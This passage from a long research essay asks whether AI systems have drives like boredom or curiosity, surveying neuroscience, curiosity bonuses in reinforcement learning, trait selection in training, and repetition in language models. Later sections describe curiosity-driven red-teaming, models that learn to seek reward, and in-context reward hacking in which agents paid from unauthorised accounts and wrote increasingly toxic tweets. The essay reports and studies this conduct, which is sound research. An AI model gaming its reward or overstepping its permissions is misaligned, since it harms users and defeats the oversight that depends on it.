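Among real mice, those with larger dopamine responses to the water in the first 100 trials ended up slower to collect it (a correlation of 0.81 between the early response and the final delay). The early response did not predict how strongly their dopamine neurons later responded to the tone, although it might be expected to if dopamine were teaching them the tone's value. A correlation in nine animals is weak evidence, and the mice may have differed from the start in how strongly they sensed the water. In the researchers' simulations, that difference alone produced a similar correlation.

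Stimulating the neurons is a better test. If dopamine carries an error, extra dopamine should strengthen whatever the mouse has just done. If dopamine sets the learning rate, extra dopamine should enlarge the correction already under way, in either direction. Coddington and colleagues matched the stimulation to natural dopamine levels and found several effects that fit a learning rate but not value learning. Their model is a form of policy-gradient learning, which needs no estimates of value.

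The learning rate may also depend on events far apart in time. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, a 2026 study, found that the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. If rewards came every ten minutes instead of every minute, a mouse would learn ten times as much from each, and about the same amount per hour. A recording of brain activity during one reward would not reveal how much the mouse would learn from it, because that depends on how long ago the last reward came.

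### Is there a common scale?

Many of these studies describe their findings as "value", which suggests that the brain scores information, water and everything else on one scale and picks the highest. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain usually works this way. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to score either, since the orange helps with thirst and the car with getting somewhere. People can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single scale allows. Neurons that seem to track value may be tracking attention, planned actions or vigour, all of which tend to increase when an animal expects something good. Hayden and Niv think that animals often learn directly what to do, as in the model by Coddington and colleagues.

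One of their arguments applies to boredom. If an apple is worth less after another apple and more after an orange, its value depends on recent history. A theorist could then explain any sequence of choices by adjusting the values to fit the history, and "value" would explain nothing that the history didn't. The earlier suggestion that boredom lowers a song's value each time it is played has the same problem. Unless someone measures the falling value separately, that account only redescribes people changing the song.

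The habenula experiment comes close to such a measurement, though of information, not boredom. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found that the regions feeding the habenula mostly carry separate components of value, while the habenula itself carries the combined value. They also found that the habenula influences the monkey's decisions, which neurons that only reflected attention might not do. Similarly, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre reports that an area of mouse cortex long associated with movement represents the value of competing options before turning a choice into an action.

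Other results suggest that such signals are limited in scope. Matsumoto, Tian and colleagues (2016) found in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner* that mouse dopamine neurons combine good and bad outcomes on one scale when rewards are scarce. When rewards are plentiful, a quick burst of activity in response to unpleasant events masks the combined signal. Miller, Botvinick and Brody found in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* that value signals there affect what an animal learns from an outcome but not which option it picks.

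The evidence supports common scales for particular trade-offs better than a single scale for everything. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it has to, and an experiment that makes a monkey weigh juice against information may be such a case. Nobody has shown that boredom appears on any of these scales. Boredom could lower the value of the current activity, or it could shift attention or speed up learning without changing any values.

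### What one moment would miss

Curiosity has control signals that can be read from brain activity, but researchers found them by separating things that normally occur together. If Ogasawara and colleagues had given extra juice for novel patterns, the same neurons' activity could have reflected the juice rather than the novelty. If White and colleagues had always revealed the outcome when the juice arrived, they could not have distinguished anticipation of the information from anticipation of the juice. More detailed recordings of the same trials would not have solved either problem.

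A signal for novelty also doesn't establish a drive to seek it. In The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador says a system "knows" a fact if it represents that fact somewhere inside it, and "cares" about the fact if it changes what the system does. The basal forebrain neurons that respond to novel objects are evidence only that a monkey knows an object is new. Researchers found evidence that it cares when they silenced the zona incerta and the monkey's preference for novelty shrank.

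If the signal sets a learning rate, silencing it might have no visible effect at first. A mouse that lost its dopamine response to the water for one trial could behave normally on that trial and the next, because a single update is so small. The experimenter would have to suppress the signal for many trials and compare the mouse's habits with those it would have developed otherwise.

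## How can training instil a preference that the trained model does not represent?

A training loop can give a bonus for novelty, and the trained network can keep a preference for novelty after the loop has stopped. How much of that preference remains depends on how the loop calculates the bonus and how its updates change the weights.

### Rewards for surprise

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way to calculate such a bonus in *A Possibility for Implementing Curiosity and Boredom in Model-Building Neural Controllers*. One network, the controller, chooses actions. A second network, the model, predicts what the agent will observe next. The controller earns an extra reward that depends on the model's error, which in its simplest form is:

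bonus = (predicted observation − actual observation)²

As the model learns to predict a place well, the bonus there falls towards zero and the controller gets little extra reward for going back, which is what "boredom" refers to in Schmidhuber's title.

An agent with this bonus could spend all its time watching television static, which nobody can predict. In a second paper that year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber rewarded improvement in the model instead:

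bonus = error before learning − error after learning

Static produces no reward under this rule because the error never falls. But improvement is harder to measure than error, and two of the best-known later methods went back to rewarding error while trying to exclude static.

Deepak Pathak and colleagues did so in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). Their system first compresses each screen of a video game into a short description, φ. A network learns φ by guessing which action led from one screen to the next, so φ tends to leave out anything unrelated to the agent's actions, such as leaves moving in the wind. A second network predicts the next description, and the agent earns a bonus for its error:

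bonus = (η / 2) × ‖predicted φ − actual φ‖²

Here η sets the size of the bonus, and the bars mean the length of the difference between two lists of numbers. With no reward from the game, an agent trained this way got through about 30 per cent of the first level of Super Mario Bros. The method still has a weakness when the agent holds a remote control that changes the channel at random, because the unpredictable pictures then depend on its actions.

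Yuri Burda and colleagues avoided predicting the future at all in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). They gave one network, f, random weights and never trained it. A second network learns to copy f's output on whatever the agent sees:

bonus = ‖copy's output − f's output‖²

Suppose f outputs 0.7 for a certain room and the copy outputs 0.1. The bonus is the squared difference, 0.36. After some visits the copy outputs 0.6, and the bonus falls to 0.01. A room the agent has never entered still earns a large bonus, because the copy has not been trained on it. This agent beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards.

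In all these designs, the networks that compute the bonus are separate from the policy, so deleting them after training does not change the policy's choices.

Deleting them may not remove every trace, though. Burda and colleagues also trained their agent to estimate two future totals, one for the game's points and one for the bonus. If these estimates share layers with the policy, the finished network may contain a forecast of novelty that a probe could find.

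### Bonuses for language models

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists intrinsic motivation as one way to make a language model explore during training, along with more random sampling, rewards for entropy, searching through partial answers, and choosing the order of the training tasks.

The older bonuses don't carry over directly to language models. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model's environment is deterministic when it writes an answer, because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. A network that predicted the next state from that text and token would always be right, so a bonus for its errors would always be zero. Tools make the environment less predictable, but for answers written without them, the bonus has to measure something else.

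The simplest choice is to add a small reward for the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which discourages the model from settling too early on one way of continuing.

Other bonuses compare whole texts. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong et al., 2024) trained one model to write prompts that provoke harmful replies from another, with extra reward for prompts unlike earlier ones. *CDE* (Dai et al., 2025) rewarded a model for answers to which it had assigned low probability, and for answers to which several estimators assigned different values. The finished models can run without the earlier prompts or the estimators.

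### Value for learning, not for acting

A policy that chooses well would seem to need some idea of what its choices are worth. Hayden and Niv, among others, have suggested that animals learn what to do directly, as policy-gradient methods do, so that the brain needn't store values at all. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that such methods remove value from acting but still need it for learning. The rule behind all of them is:

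direction of change = average of Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. The term with ∇ is the change in the weights that would most increase the logarithm of that probability. As before, Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect from the action. Each update therefore makes actions more likely in proportion to their value, so training needs a source for that value.

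REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, waits until a run ends, then adds up the rewards that followed an action and uses the sum as an estimate of Q. The immediate reward alone would not be enough. Suppose an agent can pick up 1 coin now and stop, or open a door, which earns nothing, and find 3 coins behind it. Training on immediate rewards would teach it to take the single coin, while training on totals would teach it to open the door.

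Fox and Loewenstein call these estimates "volatile" because the method discards them after each run and the policy never uses them to choose actions. Q-learning, by contrast, keeps its estimates and uses them to act. A drawback of volatile estimates is that the learner must store the whole run until the total is known.

Language models mostly learn the volatile way. According to Yang and colleagues, policy-gradient methods without a critic (a second network trained to estimate value) dominate current practice. In GRPO, one such method, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The training loop scores each answer, compares its score with the group's average, and can then discard the scores.

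A trained language model might well develop an estimate of value, either because the estimate helps it choose the next step or because it learned from human writing what promising arguments look like. The mathematics shows only that the policy can work without one.

Fox and Loewenstein also argue that a policy-gradient agent is the whole algorithm, including the part that adds up the rewards, not just the network. By that definition, the agent does represent value briefly while it learns. An investigator who examines the network after training is studying only one part of that agent, because the rest is no longer present.

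### One update by hand

The smallest possible policy chooses between two actions and has one number, a preference, for each. The preferences start at 0, so the actions are equally likely. The agent takes the second action and receives a reward of 1 for the task, plus a novelty bonus of 0.5. The baseline, the reward the training loop treats as normal, is 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The policy-gradient rule becomes:

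change = rate × (reward + bonus − baseline) × (1 if taken, otherwise 0, minus the action's probability)

second action: 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 − 1) × (1 − 0.5) = +0.025

first action: 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 − 1) × (0 − 0.5) = −0.025

The gap between the preferences is now 0.05, and the probability of the second action is 1 / (1 + e^−0.05), or about 0.512.

The bonus caused all of this change, because without it the reward would have matched the baseline and both preferences would have stayed at 0. The policy contains only two numbers, 0.025 and −0.025, and neither represents novelty or the bonus. A task reward of 1.5 with no bonus would have produced the same numbers, so even the most thorough inspection of this policy could not show that novelty contributed to them.

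Novelty and value coincide here because each run is a single choice. In a longer task, the training loop would also add later bonuses, so an action could become more likely because it led somewhere unfamiliar.

### What remains when the weights freeze

After that update, the policy favours the second action, but it doesn't yet favour novelty. If the agent next takes the first action, which is also new, and gets the same reward and bonus, the same rule applies. The gap falls from 0.05 to about −0.001, and the probability of the second action falls to 0.4997. The agent has now earned two novelty bonuses, and its policy is almost the same as at the start.

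If training stops while the policy is choosing at random, the frozen policy will keep choosing at random, and will be as likely to repeat an action as to switch. The novelty bonus could push it towards new things only by changing its weights, so the bonus has no effect once they are frozen. The policy keeps only the combined effect of earlier updates, which could be an even spread of choices, a preference for actions that happened to be new late in training, or a useful skill that the agent would never have found without exploring.

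Continual learning would remove this limit. If an agent kept updating its weights while in use, and the bonus still applied, familiar actions would keep losing their extra reward. The drive for novelty would belong to the system as a whole, and the network would need no feature representing it. An investigator would see the drive only by tracking the weights over time.

It could be a very slow kind of boredom. In the example, suppose the agent picks one action nine times out of ten and only the other now earns the bonus. Even if the bonus stayed at 0.5, the policy would take about 270 choices on average to reverse its habit, whereas a person can tire of a joke by the third telling. Larger updates would speed this up but would also overwrite more of what the agent had learned.

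Catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites old skills, is one of the main obstacles to continual learning. Another is that networks trained on a long series of tasks can gradually lose the ability to learn. To prevent this loss, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues use continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few little-used units to random values (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, 2024).

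Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has since started a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The founders aim to build a trillion-parameter network that learns from its own experience and runs on 20 watts, but they have announced no such system. In 2026, the language models in general use still run on frozen weights. They can adapt within a single prompt, but their developers resume training only to make the next version.

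Sutton and Javed also hold that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations of it always need updating. If they are right, an agent would have a reason to keep exploring even without an exploration bonus, as a gambler would if the levers' payouts kept changing.

### When the policy can see its own past

The two-action policy couldn't learn to seek novelty because nothing in its input distinguished a new action from an old one. If its input included its last action and it received the bonus only for switching, it would have a separate preference for each of the two situations, and switching would bring more reward in both. After roughly 130 visits to each situation, it would switch nine times out of ten on average.

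This habit outlasts training. The frozen policy goes on choosing whichever action it has not just taken, with no bonus and no further learning.

With only two actions, a policy trained on its own history still doesn't need a feature for novelty. It can learn two separate rules, "after the first, choose the second" and "after the second, choose the first". With thousands of possible actions, separate rules would use a lot of the network's capacity, and most would rarely be trained. A network could do better by representing how recently something occurred as a single quantity and using it for every action. Training a policy on its own history can therefore produce the kind of feature that the policy was supposed not to need.

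Agents with memory do develop elaborate internal records of where they have been. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained recurrent networks, which carry activity forward from one moment to the next, to find food, remember where it grew and survive in changing arenas. The agents developed structured exploration, memory of food patches that combined several factors, and a form of planning, though nobody had built these in. A simple reward therefore led to internal structure that an observer could find, at least with methods borrowed from neuroscience.

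Yang and colleagues define a language model's state as the prompt plus everything it has written so far, so a bonus for variety within one answer could easily teach the model to track repetition. If the bonus is instead for answers unlike the others in a group of sixteen, the model cannot determine which answer would be new, because it writes each one without access to the other fifteen. It could learn to produce unusual answers, but an unusual answer that appears sixteen times gets no bonus. The best it can do is spread its probability over many good answers.

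That case is the clearest example in current training of a value that the model does not represent. The model would reliably favour variety across its answers because it was rewarded for variety, without making any judgement about variety when producing a single answer.

### Do rewards reinforce motives as well?

On a rival view, training usually works through features. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* defines a model's motivations as high-level features that lie between its input and the lower-level features that select tokens. If a feature for helpfulness produced a rewarded answer, the update strengthens the use of that feature along with the answer. A novelty bonus would then strengthen whichever existing features had produced the novel answers, perhaps those for a playful or inquisitive character. The model learns such features from human writing,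 which portrays many curious people.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives this view some support. The researchers compared models' features before and after reinforcement learning and found small, gradual changes, mostly in formatting features in the late layers. Steering those features recovered about 80 per cent of the gains from training. They conclude that the training mainly brings out tendencies the model already had.

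If steering can reproduce four-fifths of a change, the change isn't hidden from interpretability. But the gain was in task performance, and a change in a model's preferences may not follow the same pattern. The method also uses a fixed dictionary of features, which has no entry for a feature that appears only during training. The fifth that steering did not reproduce could easily include a mild preference.

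### Why some traits spread

Whether a preference survives training depends on more than the reward. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a mathematical analysis of how language models lose variety during reinforcement learning, the probability of each possible answer changes in roughly this way:

change = learning rate × current probability × f + random variation

Here f is the answer's advantage, which includes the effect of rewards for other answers that share the same weights. If two answers have the same f, one that starts at 20 per cent gains twenty times as much probability per update as one that starts at 1 per cent. Training can therefore turn a slight initial lead into a strong preference for one way of doing things without rewarding consistency. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" and uses it to argue that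 a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning deserve more attention.

Chance can give one behaviour an initial lead over others. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small language model 60 times from the same starting point, with the same prompts in the same order. The model scored its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Every run ended with a different result. One model professed love for the universe, another was a Party loyalist, and a third wrote hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls it a toy project, and a reward this loose leaves more to chance than a test of correct answers would. Still, within each half of the runs, the training code differed only in the random seed, so nobody could have inferred the personas from reading it.

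How the reward is calculated can create a preference. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which a judge's hidden traits pass to a student model through the judge's scores. In one experiment, summing the reward over all tokens pushed the student towards short, typical answers, about 30 characters long by step 80. When the reward was averaged per token instead, the answers stayed near their original length, at about 79 characters, and the policy moved only a sixth as far.

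Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to measure such pressures. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies how parts of training make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. The researchers worry most about the strategy of reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that.

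An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, explains that a model can earn high rewards without representing reward. In the extreme case, it could memorise a good action for every training environment. Training can still favour reward-seeking over tricks that are specific to one environment if learning to seek reward in one environment also strengthens that tendency in others.

Training on varied tasks can favour a general habit over a local trick. Suppose that the trick gains 0.05 points of preference per update on its own kind of task. The habit gains only 0.02, but half of each of its gains carries over to every other kind of task.

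| Training, with the same number of updates | Local trick, gain per update | General habit, gain per update |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of task | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Ten kinds of task | 0.005 | 0.011 |

With ten kinds of task, the model practises each trick only a tenth of the time. The habit grows by 0.002 from direct practice and by 0.009 from the other nine kinds, so it now grows twice as fast as each trick.

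*Physics of RL* concedes that its assumptions are unrealistic, including the assumption that carried-over gains are additive. One reader objected that generality alone can't identify reward seeking, because arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI found that some models side more with their grader as training goes on, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model.

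Varied training could likewise favour something like boredom without any novelty bonus, because giving up on an approach that keeps failing is useful in programming, mathematics and web research alike. A habit that carries over from one task to another probably relies on weights that those tasks share, and a common feature is more likely to form there than among unrelated habits. Interpretability researchers therefore have a better chance of finding a mechanism behind a more general trait. That mechanism need not represent boredom or even measure it, just as the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small discourages repetition without measuring it.

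## Can the program around a language model supply a drive for novelty?

The program that runs a language model can add preferences to any that training leaves in the weights, because it picks each token and can insert text at any point. To make the output more novel, it has to overcome language models' strong tendency to repeat what they have just written.

### Why language models repeat themselves

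Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this tendency to repeat in *Learning to Break the Loop* by feeding a model the same sentence repeatedly. A model typically gives "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. One earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of its tokens, and further copies kept raising it until it levelled off. In an example from *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1.

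Part of the mechanism is an induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates with the sequence A B C A B. An earlier head has recorded, at C's position, that B came just before. When B appears again, the induction head finds this record and makes C more likely. The circuit helps a model pick up patterns from a prompt, but the model's output becomes part of its input, so it picks up its own patterns too. The effect also occurs in speech models. When researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations with two of them, both said it more afterward, and more insertions had a larger effect (*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, 2026).

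Researchers disagree about whether language models repeat themselves because of repetitive training text or something in the trained network. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared models trained on the same text. Each model started from two random tokens and always chose the most likely next token, given only the last two. One Pythia model ended up repeating a single token forever from 43 per cent of starts, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size did so from 5 per cent. Training text and network size therefore can't fully explain how much a model repeats itself. But in earlier experiments, changing the training text changed how much models repeated themselves, and a comparison of finished models can't overturn that result.

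A model can also repeat itself because the right next step is hard to identify. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for this. Suppose that in the training examples, the right next step of a proof follows 70 per cent of the time and a restatement of something already known follows 30 per cent of the time. A model that can't tell the right step from four wrong ones will spread the 70 per cent over all five, giving each 14 per cent. The restatement keeps its 30 per cent, which makes it the most likely option. A sampler that always takes the most likely option will then restate the same fact forever, even though most of the training examples went on to the next step.

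### Randomness, limits and blocked commands

The most common remedy is randomness. The sampler divides the network's scores by a number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A higher temperature shrinks all the scores together, as the entropy neurons do, so less likely words come up more often. At a temperature of 0, the sampler always picks the highest-scoring word.

Pipis and colleagues tested this on problems from a high-school mathematics contest, counting an answer as a loop if it repeated one long phrase at least 20 times. At a temperature of 0, a small model looped in 30 per cent of its answers, compared with 4 per cent for the larger model it had learned from. The added randomness at higher temperatures removed most of the loops, but the small model still hadn't learned the step it was missing, and its answers were still much longer than the larger model's.

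Repetition penalties act on words, but agents also repeat whole actions, and their programs have separate rules for that. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists the usual limits on turns, time and spending, which end a loop without favouring anything new. Other rules detect the repetition itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests breaking the loop once the same request appears a set number of times, or reacting when the agent's situation stops changing. The program in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) inserts a reminder after five identical requests in a row.

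Such rules can change what an agent does without changing what the model would do. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model tasks that require many tool calls. They counted a loop whenever the agent repeated a call and got the same result. The agent looped in 29.0 per cent of tasks with its full history and in 57.3 per cent when the program condensed older history into summaries. To find out why, they took 300 of these histories and deleted the record of the agent's latest call from one copy of each. The agent repeated that call 48.8 per cent of the time without the record and 3.3 per cent with it.

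Chen and colleagues then added a blocker that answered repeated calls with the earlier result instead of running them. In 71.3 per cent of tasks, the model still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8 per cent without the blocker. They also trained the model on 8,000 cases in which the agent had looped and later done something else, teaching it to prefer the later action. The share of tasks with a repeated proposal fell to 13.6 per cent. The completed calls alone might not distinguish the blocked agent from the retrained one, but only the retrained one would propose fewer repeated calls in another program.

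### A model left to continue its own text

Blocking repetition doesn't necessarily make a model's output interesting. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) tested what else a program would have to do. The main experiments used a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. The model was given one opening sentence, such as "Her brother collected sounds the way other children collected stones", and continued from it for 4,500 tokens, with no task and no way to stop. It usually got stuck repeating itself within a few hundred tokens. In one run, it repeated "Highly recommended" for 2,000 tokens.

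Ono Filho had built an elaborate program to prevent this, based on theories of human creativity. It monitored the text for sudden jumps and stagnation, had a second model review promising passages, and changed the subject after repeated stagnation. Ono Filho then tested the program's parts in four sets of experiments, with 24 conditions in all. Most of the benefit came from two simple operations. *Habituation* is a repetition penalty that divides a token's probability by 1.15 for each time it appeared in the last 512 tokens, so five uses roughly halve it. *Interruption* inserts the start of a new subject at regular intervals, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,".

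Claude Opus 5 read the 600 tokens before each 96-token passage, then scored the passage from 0 to 10. It scored every passage five times, and Ono Filho used the median. The passages started 32 tokens after an interruption, so they contained only the model's own words. Each figure below is an average over the same ten opening sentences.

| Program | Surprise | Connection | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
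| No intervention | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.52 |
| Habituation | 1.60 | 1.32 | 4.40 |
| Interruption every 150 tokens | 2.48 | 3.03 | 5.35 |
| Both | 3.02 | 3.68 | 6.12 |
| Original elaborate program | 2.70 | 1.85 | 6.02 |

Adding interruption to habituation raised surprise by 1.42 points (95 per cent interval 0.92 to 2.03) and connection, which measures how well a passage links distant ideas, by 2.37. Much of the gain in connection came from repetition that the judge scored wrongly. The program rotated through four opening phrases, and the model learned the rotation and often repeated what it had written the last time a phrase appeared. The judge scored these copied passages as clever links to earlier material, or as new material if the original was more than 600 tokens back. Excluding them left a gain of 1.19 in surprise but only 0.71 in connection.

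Ono Filho repeated the main comparison on ten new opening sentences, with predictions written in advance and an interruption every 300 tokens. Surprise rose by 1.48 points, or 0.82 without copied passages. Habituation made no clear difference to the interrupted text this time, so interruption appears to matter more than habituation.

The improvement came from introducing a new subject. A paragraph break every 300 tokens had no detectable effect, and inserting "And so, as before," seemed if anything to make the text duller. Giving the model a piece of its own earlier text was as bad as not intervening. Deleting everything except the opening sentence and the new phrase worked better than keeping all the earlier text, probably in part because the model then had nothing to copy.

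Ono Filho's program supplied novelty, but hardly a drive to seek it. A bored person changes the subject because the old one has gone stale, so a theory of boredom would suggest that the timing of an interruption matters. Ono Filho's monitor could time interruptions by what was happening in the text, such as a return to an earlier subject, but a clock set to a similar rate did just as well (3.08 points of surprise against 3.09), even though it didn't respond to the text at all. The new subjects also came from phrases that Ono Filho had written.

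The scores depend heavily on one judge. A model from another company ranked a sample of passages similarly (a correlation of 0.75 for surprise). Three human readers agreed with the judge less closely (0.58). The passages they read came from an earlier version of the study and could include the inserted phrases.

The improvement was also local. When the judge read each 4,500-token text as a whole, no condition averaged more than 2.5 out of 10 on any measure. Text interrupted every 150 tokens scored 0.10 for surprise, compared with 1.40 for habituation alone, because it kept starting again. In a programming task, interruptions raised the number of different working solutions from 1.8 to 5.1 per run, but the best solution was no better. The program had no means of keeping the good parts of what it produced.

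### Agents whose owners want novelty

People can do that selecting. Moltbook is a social network where only AI agents post, but a human owner sets up each agent and can adjust it. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments from 181,585 agents between January and June 2026, and analysed the 30,076 agents that posted regularly. The researchers converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distances between posts. Identical posts are 0 apart, and unrelated posts by different people on Reddit are about 0.89 apart.

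Among agents active for at least eight weeks, the average distance between an agent's posts in the same week was 0.49, compared with 0.79 for a Reddit user. That distance shrank by about 0.013 a week over an agent's first four weeks. But about one in eight agents ranked in the top fifth both for variety within their own posts and for difference from other agents.

Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 whose agents differed more than average from their peers. When asked to pick up to three qualities by which they judged their agent, 68.6 per cent of owners with more varied agents chose originality, compared with 38.9 per cent of the others. Both groups noticed repetition about equally often and adjusted their agents about equally often, but owners of varied agents were more likely to have last changed the model's settings, tools or sources of information, while the others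 were more likely to have last changed its memory. One owner gave his agent books and long conversations instead of a narrow task.

If these owners caused the variety, the drive for novelty on Moltbook lies partly outside the software. An owner who notices that an agent has become dull and gives it something new to read serves the same function as boredom in a person, and does so more flexibly than a clock does.

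The study can't show that they caused it. The researchers didn't randomly assign owners to value originality, and they chose whom to interview by how novel the owners' agents already were. Owners may come to value originality because their agents happen to write varied posts. A better underlying model or a broader task could explain both the variety and the owner's attitude, and some owners may have written posts themselves. The survey is also small. On originality, it compares 24 of 35 owners with 7 of 18, and the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 52 percentage points. An experiment could settle more of this by giving new reading material to randomly chosen agents and not to the rest.

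Lai and colleagues also found that when a community had a larger share of novel agents than usual, the other agents there wrote slightly more varied posts. Again, something else, such as a week with more interesting news, could have caused both increases.

### Boredom as a thermostat

A designer could also build boredom in as a component. *The Regulatory Character of Boredom in AI* (Schöfer, Danckert and colleagues, ESANN 2025) describes a model with three groups of 75 simulated neurons. The first group represents engagement and suppresses the second, which represents boredom. When engagement falls, the boredom group becomes active and excites the third group, a control unit, which stimulates engagement again. The design resembles Trudel and colleagues' idea that people keep their engagement within a preferred range.

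The simulation covered two seconds. After half a second, the researchers began gradually reducing the input to the engagement group. Boredom rose, the control unit switched on and engagement recovered. This cycle repeated as the input kept falling, until the researchers restored the input at 1.2 seconds.

This shows only that the loop can work as a regulator. The control unit raises engagement directly. Nothing in the simulation looks for a better activity, and there are no activities to choose from. The researchers also set the lower limit of the healthy range afterward, at the point where the control unit had switched on, so the unit could hardly have responded at the wrong level.

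The model is, however, an unusually clear example of a control signal. The boredom group represents no particular activity, and an experimenter could eliminate the response by silencing 75 known cells, so boredom can be built into a system as a regulator without being hard to find.

### Optimisation without training

A program can also create a preference that nobody designed. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) studies in-context reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, a system learns during training to raise its score in ways its designers didn't intend. In-context reward hacking happens without any change to the model's weights. The model's output affects its surroundings, which affect its next input, and over several rounds the model makes more progress on the stated goal but also causes more of some harmful side effect.

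In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets about news stories. Another model judged whether each new tweet was more engaging than the last, and the more engaging tweet went into the next prompt with a request to improve on it. Over about ten rounds on 100 topics, the tweets became more engaging but also more toxic. A tweet about a deadly crowd crush in Seoul went from "Tragic news" to demanding change "or it could be YOUR city next". Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxicity reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Among three Claude 3 models, the effect was worse in the larger ones.

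In another experiment, agents carried out simulated tasks in which some tool calls failed. For example, if an account held too little money to pay a bill, an agent might pay from a different account without permission. As the errors accumulated, agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 completed more tasks but also committed more serious violations.

These are old models, and other AI models did the scoring. The mechanism is still general, because it needs only variation and a rule for what to keep. Ono Filho's program produced variation but had no such rule. A program that compared each new passage with everything before it, and kept the least familiar, would presumably increase novelty gradually in the same way, with frozen weights and no novelty bonus. Its text might also drift towards gibberish, as the tweets drifted towards anger.

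The model may well have represented anger while it wrote an angry tweet. But it didn't need to represent a preference for more anger each round, because the comparison and the request for improvement came from the program.

### Does the drive belong to the tool or to the AI?

One could object that none of this tells us anything about the AI's values. A sampler's penalty may remove repetition from a model that would otherwise repeat itself, just as a spell-checker may remove every error from a letter without making the writer care about spelling. The blocker that Chen and colleagues tested supports this objection, because the model kept proposing the same calls. A measurement by Ono Filho also supports it, since interruptions that kept the earlier text barely changed the activity deep in the network but scored about as well as a version that changed it a lot.

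Crediting the program's work to the model can also mislead researchers. In the first version of Ono Filho's analysis, some scored passages contained the inserted phrases. The judge treated those phrases as the model's own writing, which made longer intervals appear better. Most of that advantage disappeared once the phrases were excluded.

The usual reply is that people always use the network together with a sampler, a memory and a set of instructions. If the combination reliably avoids repetition, users can rely on that, whichever part is responsible. There is also no neutral surrounding program that would show what the model prefers on its own. A temperature of 0 is still a sampler setting, and the models tested by Pipis and colleagues looped most at that setting, so their tendency to repeat themselves was partly due to the sampler.

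The right view depends on what someone needs to predict. A company that downloads a model's weights to run in its own software should disregard the original program's penalties and blockers, as should a researcher who wants to know what training did. A regulator investigating a product that posts increasingly toxic messages should consider the whole system, because inspecting the network one message at a time could miss the cause.

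When the program and the model share the work, neither view fits neatly. If the program detects five identical requests and inserts a reminder, the model can read it and try any number of other approaches, so the system as a whole could respond to staleness as flexibly as a bored person does. Whether it does depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues prompted their small model to reflect on its situation whenever it got stuck, it still looped in 55.3 per cent of tasks, against 57.3 per cent without the prompt.

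## Do AI agents left without a task show boredom or curiosity?

People with nothing to do look for something to do, and some even give themselves electric shocks. Several researchers have put AI agents in a similar position by giving them a memory, tools and no task. The agent's behavior could come from the model, the prompt or the loop that keeps the model running. The most useful comparisons change only one of these.

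### Ten hours to fill

In *Does AI Get Bored?*, Kellogg informally tested about 14 models by telling them they had ten hours to use however they wanted. A program simulated the time by counting tokens. GPT-5 had a budget of 100,000 tokens, so after writing 30,000 it had seven hours left. The only reply a model received was the time remaining.

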